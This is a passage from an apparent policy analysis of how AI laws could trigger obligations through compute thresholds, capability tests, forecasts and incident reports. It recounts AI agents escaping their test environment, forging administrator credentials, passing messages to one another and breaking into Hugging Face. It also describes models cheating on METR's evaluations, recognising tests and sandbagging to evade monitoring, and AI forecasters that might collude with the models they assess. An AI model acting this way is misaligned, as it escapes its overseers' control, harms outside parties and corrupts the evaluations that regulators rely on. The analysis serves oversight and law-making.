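| 5 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 1 year |

Published claims about individual advances vary much more than the rows of this table. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much data. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's claim that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, is akin to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Neither figure is a yearly rate. Griffin is a single architecture, and Brown's comparison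 concerns inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, which a training threshold does not count.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, was an early example of the problem. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding in 2024, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Caputo worried in 2025 that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, was running out of data, and that thresholds would lose their meaning as companies turned to other methods. But even if pretraining does not stall, a threshold that measures one source of capability becomes less accurate whenever another source grows.

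The compute count is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, or to repeat part of a run after a failure. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 10²⁵ to generate data. Its total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ if data generation counts and 9.5 × 10²⁵ if it doesn't. The FRONTIER Act counts pretraining and reinforcement learning but does not mention data generation. It also adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning without specifying who must have carried out the original run, so a start-up that adapted another company's freely available model might qualify as a frontier developer.

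Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the leading companies' newest models will probably exceed any threshold that legislators set today, so these disputes matter more for companies a year or two behind. Those companies have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that some would cut training short and release models that make more errors as a result.

### Who may change the figure, and in which direction

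A regulator that wants to cover only the leading developers should raise its compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. If it wants to cover every model above a given level of danger, it should instead lower the threshold as efficiency improves.

The FRONTIER Act adopts the second aim but grants only the power that suits the first. It directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best separates models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. But the Under Secretary may only increase the figures, and the reviews required at least every two years need only cover whether an increase is warranted. If a review in 2029 found that models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations presented catastrophic risk, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold unless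 Congress amended the law.

One argument for this restriction is that an official with the power to lower thresholds could bring hundreds of small companies under the law, a decision Congress may want to make itself. Inflation is also a good reason to raise the dollar figures from time to time. But the bill has weaker safeguards against removing companies. An administration that disliked the law could raise the top spending threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, which might empty the tier without a vote in Congress. By contrast, raising the bank-size thresholds in 2018 required a statute. An administration raising the AI threshold would still have to go through public notice and comment, justify the new figure under the bill's criteria and wait at least 180 days for it to take effect, so a court could stop an increase that had no real basis.

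The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's thresholds. It must amend them when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art, and the law lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as possible reasons, which could justify a decrease. The Commission describes the purpose as continuing to single out the most advanced models, which could equally justify an increase. The law does not settle which of the two aims should prevail.

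California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note. The department can recommend broadening or narrowing the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

A statute could instead lower the compute figure automatically, for example by dividing it by three every year. No official would need to act, but if the rate were wrong, the error would compound. If efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold after four years would be about a fifth of what it should be. Errors would be easier to correct if an official could raise or lower the figure using a published method for measuring efficiency.

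### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies. Their sample clause covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and in ways legislators can follow more easily. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups and focuses scarce government expertise on the companies where it matters most.

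They also argue that much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a capable autonomous agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weaker model that does. Using the two together creates a risk that a rule testing each model separately could miss. Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, since the company can report on all its systems at regular intervals and disclose major decisions in between.

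A developer might try to avoid a spending trigger by spreading its spending across several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other fields, for example through banking law's common-control tests, and that evasion would be conspicuous because there are so few companies at the frontier.

The FRONTIER Act is a hybrid, with financial tests that apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its $1 billion spending threshold is easier to reach than the sample clause's because it covers 36 months, but it counts only past spending. A new laboratory that planned to spend $2 billion evenly over a calendar year would fall under the sample clause from the first day. Under the bill, the laboratory would reach $1 billion after six months and, if it also had enough revenue to qualify, would then have 90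 days to publish its framework. However, a regulator can verify past spending more easily than a plan.

The main objection is that a small firm may reach the same capability later. If a dangerous capability costs $500 million to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $56 million in two years and $6 million in four. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest firms would then not be enough. They think it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would bring their own dangers, but they admit they have no very good answer for less advanced systems. They favour heavy investment in making infrastructure more resilient, and warn that strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty.

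Legislators can cover some small models by lowering the threshold for a dangerous field. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but lowered it to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, and because it covers only models trained on broad data, it would not cover a specialized biology model of any size. Its emergency power also applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use the bill to suspend a small firm's model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, even if the model threatened mass casualties.

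## Triggers based on capability tests and risk forecasts

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train. Under a capability trigger, a mandate instead takes effect if a test finds that a model has a certain dangerous ability. But small choices in the test's design can change the result.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) is an early attempt to explain how to choose such triggers. Companies had already published capability thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and discloses the financial interest, wants each capability to be testable, to have a plausible route to very large harm, and to have some chance of emerging fairly soon. It should also require safeguards that are hard enough to build that developers must prepare them early, since they could adopt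 simple ones at once. His six candidates are basic and advanced chemical and biological weapons, broad cyber operations, the discovery of software flaws, persuasion, and automated AI research.

### From a feared harm to a passing mark

A legislature worried about cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and banks first has to decide how much harm would justify a mandate. Karnofsky looks for threats with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused $10 billion in damage, by one estimate. Karnofsky thinks the case for costly safeguards is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some other risks, and notes that software makers might use the same AI models to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

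The legislature then has to name the ability that would make such attacks more likely. Karnofsky proposes the ability to dramatically accelerate the discovery of valuable, previously unknown flaws. "Dramatically" has to be defined with a number before anyone can test for it. He says that phrases in company frameworks, such as "meaningfully improved assistance," also leave a lot of room for interpretation.

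For the test, he suggests starting from a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could realistically run. Here, experienced researchers would try to find many more flaws with the model's help than they normally do. That is slow and expensive, so testers would also design cheaper tests that any model capable of passing the limit eval should pass. A model that fails a cheaper test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it. The cheaper tests therefore work well while models are weak and become less useful as models improve.

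MIRI's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) challenges the part of this argument that treats a failed test as reassuring. Tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or given the model too little time. A model's failure on a test is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard to draw out the ability as a determined attacker would.

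Setting a passing mark takes a good deal of judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model predicted whether altered virus shells would package successfully. Astra scored 0.528, below the preliminary mark of 0.600 that OpenAI set on expert advice, but it would have passed if the mark had been 0.500. For two newer tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting the marks was difficult.

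The legislature still has to say who runs the test, what access they get and what happens if the result is unclear. On the last question, Karnofsky argues that if a model passes a limit eval, developers should assume it might well be dangerous in real use and act accordingly, because nobody would have a practical way to check.

### A sample clause and its weak points

A clause for the cyber example might read:

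1. A model has the listed capability if it produces working exploits for previously unknown flaws in at least two of five target systems, with no human help after the first instruction.
2. A laboratory that the regulator assigns must test the model before the developer puts it to use, inside or outside the company, and every six months after that. The regulator picks the targets, all fully updated, after the developer has submitted the model.
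3. The developer must supply a version without refusal training or filters and let the laboratory read the model's reasoning. The laboratory makes ten attempts on each target.
4. If the laboratory cannot reach a result, the model counts as having the capability until a later test shows otherwise.
5. While a model has the capability, the developer must encrypt its weights, monitor all its use and withhold it from the public until an outside test finds that its safeguards block such attacks.

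The number of attempts in paragraph 3 can decide the test result, so a statute that let the laboratory choose the number would also let it control the result. Suppose each attempt on a target has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. With one attempt per target, the model has about an 8% chance of breaking into at least two of the five targets. With ten attempts per target, the chance is about 95%.

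Paragraph 1 also excludes human help, although criminals can give a model unlimited help. A model that needed one hint per target from a mediocre hacker might fail the test and still be very dangerous. The laboratory could test people and models together, but that would take longer and the result would depend on which people it recruited.

Using fully updated targets stops developers from training on the answers. It also changes the test's difficulty over time, because defenders will use AI to remove flaws, so a model that passed in 2027 might fail in 2029. That is reasonable for browsers, where better defences reduce the danger, but an old industrial controller that nobody updates would be as vulnerable as before.

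The test can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents running a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a third-party AI platform. A law that required such tests would therefore need rules on containing them. Paragraph 2 also provides no protection while the model is still in training.

### How the scoring can decide the result

Suppose a law requires an audit once a model's 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted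 hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR published three estimates, which would have had different effects under a 40-hour trigger:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Fires on the estimate? | Fires only if the whole interval is above 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
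| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Unclear |

The trigger would not have fired under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure. It would have fired under either of the other estimates, unless the law also required confidence that the true value was above 40 hours. If the law required only that the interval reach 40 hours, the trigger would have fired even under the standard method, though by a narrow margin.

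The estimates are so far apart because they depend on how testers score cheating. If a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two, its success rate is 40% when testers count cheating as failure, 67% when they discard the tasks it cheated on, and 80% when they count cheating as success.

METR's standard method is probably the best of the three for measuring whether a model can do the work as intended, but a law that relied on it could give developers a bad incentive. Training a model not to cheat might lead it to solve more tasks honestly, which would raise its measured time horizon. A developer just below the threshold would therefore have a reason not to fix the cheating. A law could reduce this problem by treating a high cheating rate as a separate reason for an audit.

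METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This approach was sensible, but it would be hard to turn into a trigger that takes effect automatically.

Refusals cause a similar problem. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI reports a score of 48% for Astra, or 63% after adjusting for questions the model refused to answer. Both scores are above the indicative mark of 36%, but only the adjusted score would pass a mark of 50%. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* attributes the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores mostly to this adjustment, which counts a refusal as a success. OpenAI intends the adjusted score as a cautious upper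 bound, but a regulator that used it would sometimes penalize a developer for training its model to refuse.

### How developers have applied their own thresholds

Developers have sometimes acted before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with biological weapons to need the company's AI Safety Level 3 protections, so it released the model with those protections.

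OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

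On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it from an ordinary account. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days later, with its most advanced cyber capabilities restricted.

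This evidence would probably have triggered the sample clause if the browser and the operating system had been among its five targets and Astra had needed no human help. OpenAI's own wording is less clear. Its announcement gives examples from browser software and one operating system, and a developer that wanted to avoid the finding could have argued that these were not "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though the wording did not require it.

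Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

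Shortly before, Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold had referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but the new wording describes a more demanding ability. A model that greatly helped a capable team without replacing its best scientist could meet the old threshold but not the new one.

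*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the later Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but objects that the finding depended on subjective evaluations. These may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Anthropic also disclosed no independent assessment of CB risks, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks.

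Anthropic has also moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company's February 2026 policy puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. By then the model was doing so well on many of the concrete tests that their results were no longer decisive. Legislators who want a capability trigger would therefore adopt yes-or-no thresholds just as one of the main developers has found them less useful.

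### What changes when the finding has a legal cost

These examples suggest that developers can make findings against their own interest. But the developers chose the thresholds, tests and consequences themselves, and OpenAI could release Astra as soon as it was satisfied with its own safeguards. A Critical label may even help advertise a powerful model.

A legal mandate would give the developer a financial reason to test less. Suppose a finding would delay a release at a cost of $500 million, and another month of testing would raise the chance of a finding from 50% to 80%. The extra month would cost the developer an expected $150 million, on top of the cost of the tests. Even an honest company could decide that it had tested enough. Its lawyers would also object to the phrase "cannot rule out" in internal documents if it triggered the mandate.

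The legal standard of proof also matters. OpenAI could act on a suspicion in August because nobody would challenge its decision. If a regulator imposed the same measures, the developer could challenge the passing mark, the choice of experts and the way testers handled cheating. Courts are used to such disputes, but the model might be on sale while they decided.

A law could deal with this by copying OpenAI's two steps. It could require encryption, monitoring and further testing as soon as a laboratory cannot rule out the capability, since these measures cost relatively little. It could ban release only after a positive finding.

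### Saturated tests, weak testing and models that recognize a test

A test becomes saturated when recent models all score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. For this reason, OpenAI has retired both automated tests it used for its lower cyber threshold. On a newer test, ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects memory inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different historical flaw and used that. OpenAI built a replacement test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

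A statute that named a particular test could be out of date within a year. It would be better to define the capability in law and have the regulator replace the tests. However, an official could then control the trigger by choosing an easy or impossible test. Tests can also contain simple mistakes. In one biology test, a variable name included "single_true", and some early versions of Astra inferred from it that each question had one correct answer.

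Testers sometimes put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. In a Mythos 5.1 test on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic limited the model to one million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The outside review estimates that the humans received two to ten times the model's resources. More computing time might have raised the model's score, and an attacker with a large budget could provide it.

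Some models also notice when someone is testing them. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found this awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Awareness alone does not mean that a model changes its behaviour, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring. Astra can also control its written reasoning much better than earlier models. In one set of tests, it followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

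OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that a laboratory might not notice if a model hid its abilities, but not that Astra does so without being told to. METR raises a related concern about cheating. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, but if a later model misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider whether that model had only learned to avoid detection.

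Several tests are better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three independent tests detects 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A rule triggered by any positive result catches 97% of the dangerous models but flags 27% of the safe ones. A rule that requires two positive results catches 78% and flags only 3%, which is better than a single test on both measures. However, a model that recognizes tests might underperform on all three, and the extra tests would add much less.

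Outside testers have less reason to stop early, but their independence depends on the terms of their agreement with the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's biological capabilities on a version that refused fewer requests and had OpenAI's production filters switched off. A law could require developers to give testers that kind of access and the right to publish their findings.

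The hardest problem is what to do when the evidence remains uncertain. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that no laboratory can ethically test whether a model helps someone build and release a novel biological weapon, so testers have to rely on partial evidence. They need evidence about the whole process to conclude that the model crosses the threshold, but a single missing step is enough to conclude that it doesn't. This favours a finding of "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest.

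Paragraph 4 of the sample clause reverses that bias by placing the burden of proof on the developer. But if no test can prove that a model lacks an ability, a cautious laboratory could call every test a model failed inconclusive, and the clause would cover every model. The essay on warning levels suggests a more moderate solution, in which developers commit in advance to safeguards based on things they can measure, such as how quickly novices complete part of a process or how often an expert has to correct the model. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) likewise proposes using the abilities that come before a dangerous one to make thresholds more workable. The burden could then shift to the developer only after a model reached a warning level, so the clause would not cover clearly weaker models.

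### Forecasts as triggers

Even a good capability test detects only abilities that already exist. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) argues that detection may come too late, or that the dangerous change may occur in an ability nobody measures. He proposes using the forecast probability of a disaster as the trigger instead.

Under his proposal, a government agency or its contractor would build a set of AI forecasters from several frontier models. The forecasters would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if current and planned development continued. If the combined estimate passed a threshold, frontier development would pause and human auditors would investigate.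 Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

The forecasts have to be conditional because the regulator will act on them. A forecaster that expected a pause would otherwise report a low probability of disaster, and the regulator might then see no reason to order one. Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. His example has five terms:

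| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for developers before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

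The terms are precise, but the last one could be very hard to settle after a real attack. If the regulator pauses the release, the condition is never met, so nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

The forecast also leaves out the risk if the model is not released. Suppose the risk is 2% if OpenAI releases the model and 1.9% if it does not, because a rival already sells a similar one. Pausing the release would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Abaluck recognizes this limitation and thinks conditional forecasts can show that some action is necessary without showing which action would work.

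Abaluck's evidence that AI can forecast well comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of forecasts on questions whose answers later become known. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Abaluck finds that models trained with more compute tend to forecast better. The model he would have predicted to be best in 2025–26 also beat the best models from 2024 by a margin unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013).

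The best models now seem comparable to the median member of the public who took part, but still worse than superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy. This comparison is indirect because the human forecasts date from July 2024, and Abaluck linked them to the current results through models that appeared in both periods. He expects inside information to help the AI forecasters, and would add superforecasters' predictions at longer intervals until the models match them.

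Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to check than forecasts on ordinary questions. Suppose a forecaster puts a yearly risk at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%. This tenfold underestimate makes its expected Brier score only 0.000081 worse than a perfect forecaster's. GPT-4.1 beat an older model on ForecastBench by about 0.015, or 185 times that difference. A forecaster could therefore rank near the top and still be badly wrong about the events that matter most.

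Abaluck would first test the forecasters on events that happen more often, such as model release dates, the results of unreleased models on future benchmarks, and security failures short of disaster. The forecasters could also predict how much one model can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview sped up one small training program by a factor of about 52, compared with four for a skilled human. Success on such questions would be encouraging but would not prove that the forecasters could predict a biological attack.

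He leaves the threshold open. In his view, a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, but a much lower risk might also justify a pause. Whether a trigger fires also depends on how risks are combined. He mentions using the largest of the individual probabilities. Under that rule, three independent risks of 4% each would not set off a 10% trigger, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 11.5%.

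The forecasters might also collude with the models they assess. To guard against this, Abaluck proposes using models from different companies, hiding from developers which ones are in use, and responding harshly to any detected communication between the two sides. The forecasters would run in secure environments and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. This would also protect trade secrets. Developers that deliberately hid information could lose permission to train or deploy models and face civil or criminal penalties. Abaluck doubts that anyone could entirely prevent frontier models from hiding code from the forecasters.

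Forecasters perform at about the level of the median public participant, so an automatic pause would rely heavily on unproven forecasts. A sharp rise in the forecast would be better used to trigger an immediate capability test, possibly months before the next scheduled one. A false alarm would then take up a few weeks of laboratory time, and the regulator would gain a record of how often the forecasts had been right.

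## Triggers based on incidents

An incident is something a model has already done, often in a way no tester planned, whereas capability tests and forecasts estimate what a model could do. A law that uses incidents as triggers needs four steps. It must define an incident, require developers to report one within a set time, make someone assess the report, and impose a stricter duty if the assessment finds a serious problem. Without the last two steps, the government collects reports but the developer faces no new duties.

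California's Senate Bill 53 covers the first two steps. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the office or the attorney general may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. None of the recipients has to act on them. The public cannot get the reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive versions that omit details companies regard as trade secrets. In 2027, the office will begin producing its own report on incidents.

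The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, goes slightly further by requiring the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review every incident report from a developer. The bill sets no deadline for the review and attaches no consequence to it. Unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation, a report need only contain the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The incident provisions include no power to demand logs or question staff. Congress would receive anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting by January 2028.

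### Four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but they differ on whether someone has to be hurt for an incident to count. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes the state's list. In the California statute, two of the four kinds count only if they cause death or bodily injury.

| Kind of incident | Harm needed under the FRONTIER Act | Harm needed under SB 53 |
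|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | None | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | None | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk | None, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

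The FRONTIER Act covers many near misses on paper, but it does not define "loss of control". If an agent breaks out of its test environment and the developer shuts it down an hour later, one lawyer could argue that the developer lost control for an hour, and another that it never lost control because the off switch worked. The deception clause sensibly excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit it. In other cases, the developer is the first to judge whether the deception "materially" increased the risk, when it decides whether to report.

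The harm clause is also ambiguous. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 40 people, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, because the harm fell short of the threshold. A regulator could answer that the risk was of a larger attack and that any harm from that risk counts. Congress could settle this by requiring developers to report any death.

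The bill's emergency orders depend on the same threshold, which is far higher than the one for reporting. A near miss could support an order if it revealed a present or impending risk of harm on that scale. If a model escaped, stole a hospital's records and caused $20 million in damage, the developer would probably have to report a loss of control. But the report would lead to nothing stricter unless the Secretary found that the same model could cause at least $1 billion in damage.

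### The reporting clocks

California requires incident reports within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. IAPP's *A view from DC* lists incident reporting among the features that all three state frameworks share, so Illinois requires it too.

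The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by keeping its investigation open. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. However, the bill phrases this duty as an exception to the 72-hour rule, so a developer could argue that in these cases it has to notify only law enforcement, not the Under Secretary.

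Trahan's November revision would extend reporting to near misses. How much this adds depends on the definition of a near miss, because the July text already covers a loss of control that harms nobody. The revision would add most if the definition included failed attempts and events that a developer could argue were not a loss of control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's August technical report traces the events back to May. An agent in a training run needed internet access to complete a task, so it tried to get online through Artifactory, a server that supplied agents with software packages. It failed, but other agents began leaving messages for one another on the server. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

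In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights on the server. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were online again within about a day. Between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems to look for material that would help them solve their test tasks, and downloaded four private code repositories.

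OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this well before the break-in. The table shows when a report would have been due if the reporting period had started on each date.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | Due under a 72-hour clock | Due under a 15-day clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team had seen an agent use the message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
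| 27 June | Responders had traced suspicious network activity to agents using the server as a message board and a route into the network | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Responders had found that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

With a 72-hour reporting deadline, the government would have received a report before the break-in if the clock had started on any of the first three dates, but with a 15-day deadline, only the May date would have been early enough. The dates matter only if the events qualified as incidents, and under SB 53, which was already in force, they probably did not. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so neither the weights clause nor the loss-of-control clause applied. The deception clause might have applied, since the agents forged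 administrator credentials and planted a false software image under a trusted name. But OpenAI could have replied that forging a credential is ordinary hacking and that the test was supposed to elicit hacking.

The FRONTIER Act's definition fits better. OpenAI's list of key events includes no theft of model weights, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so the clause most likely to apply is loss of control. By 5 July, agents had created their own accounts on a server outside their test environment and had run commands there for days, so it would be hard to say that OpenAI still controlled them. It is less clear that the clause covers the May events, because a developer could reasonably describe a few agents getting online as cheating rather than loss of control. If "loss of control" covered only harm to outside systems that the developer knew about, the reporting period would have started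 on 20 July. The law would then have produced no earlier warning, because OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

The case also raises the question of whose knowledge counts. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the message board's significance in early July, though other staff had seen it in May. A clock that starts when "the developer" learns something should start when any employee responsible for the system learns it, because otherwise a company with poor internal communication gets more time.

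Under the FRONTIER Act, even a prompt report would not have stopped OpenAI from resuming its tests on 7 July. The Secretary would have struggled to justify an emergency order when the most serious thing the agents were then known to have done was take over one of OpenAI's own servers.

The victim made the first report to the authorities. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had told law enforcement, without knowing whose agent was responsible. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company in that position could file a report as a member of the public. The Under Secretary must review a developer's report but "may" review one from the public. Review of a victim's report should also be compulsory, since the victim has less reason than the developer to play down what happened.

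The independent assessment came later and had a narrow scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that METR and Redwood Research, another research firm, analysed the agents' behaviour in 91 pages, but that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June or the 27 June decision to let the test continue, the events a regulator would most need to understand. If the developer commissions the assessment, the statute should at least specify the period it must cover.

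### A stricter duty that could have applied in time

A legislature could tie a binding mandate to a specific incident, such as a model gaining access to a network, account or system without its operator's authorization. The developer would then have to stop the affected runs within 24 hours and could not resume them until an outside examiner confirmed that the containment works.

On 5 July this clause would have applied without a debate about catastrophic risk. OpenAI stopped the agents' access that day but then decided for itself that the repaired server was safe. An examiner who checked only the repair might have agreed, because the agents got out the second time through a different flaw that nobody knew about. A better examination would have let the agents try to escape from a copy of the system with no connection to the real internet. Since they got online within about a day of the restart,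 a test of a few days might well have caught the problem.

The clause would be burdensome if small violations are common. A developer whose agents reach a forbidden website 200 times a year cannot wait for an examiner every time. The statute could require only a stop and a record for minor events, and reserve the outside examination for cases in which an agent obtains administrator rights, reaches an outside system or repeats something the developer thought it had fixed. OpenAI is developing a similar scheme, with severity levels that determine which behaviours staff must escalate and how the company responds. It also plans to clarify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it. A law could require such a scheme and set its minimum levels, so that a company could not relax them after a year with few incidents.

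### Why developers might look less or report less

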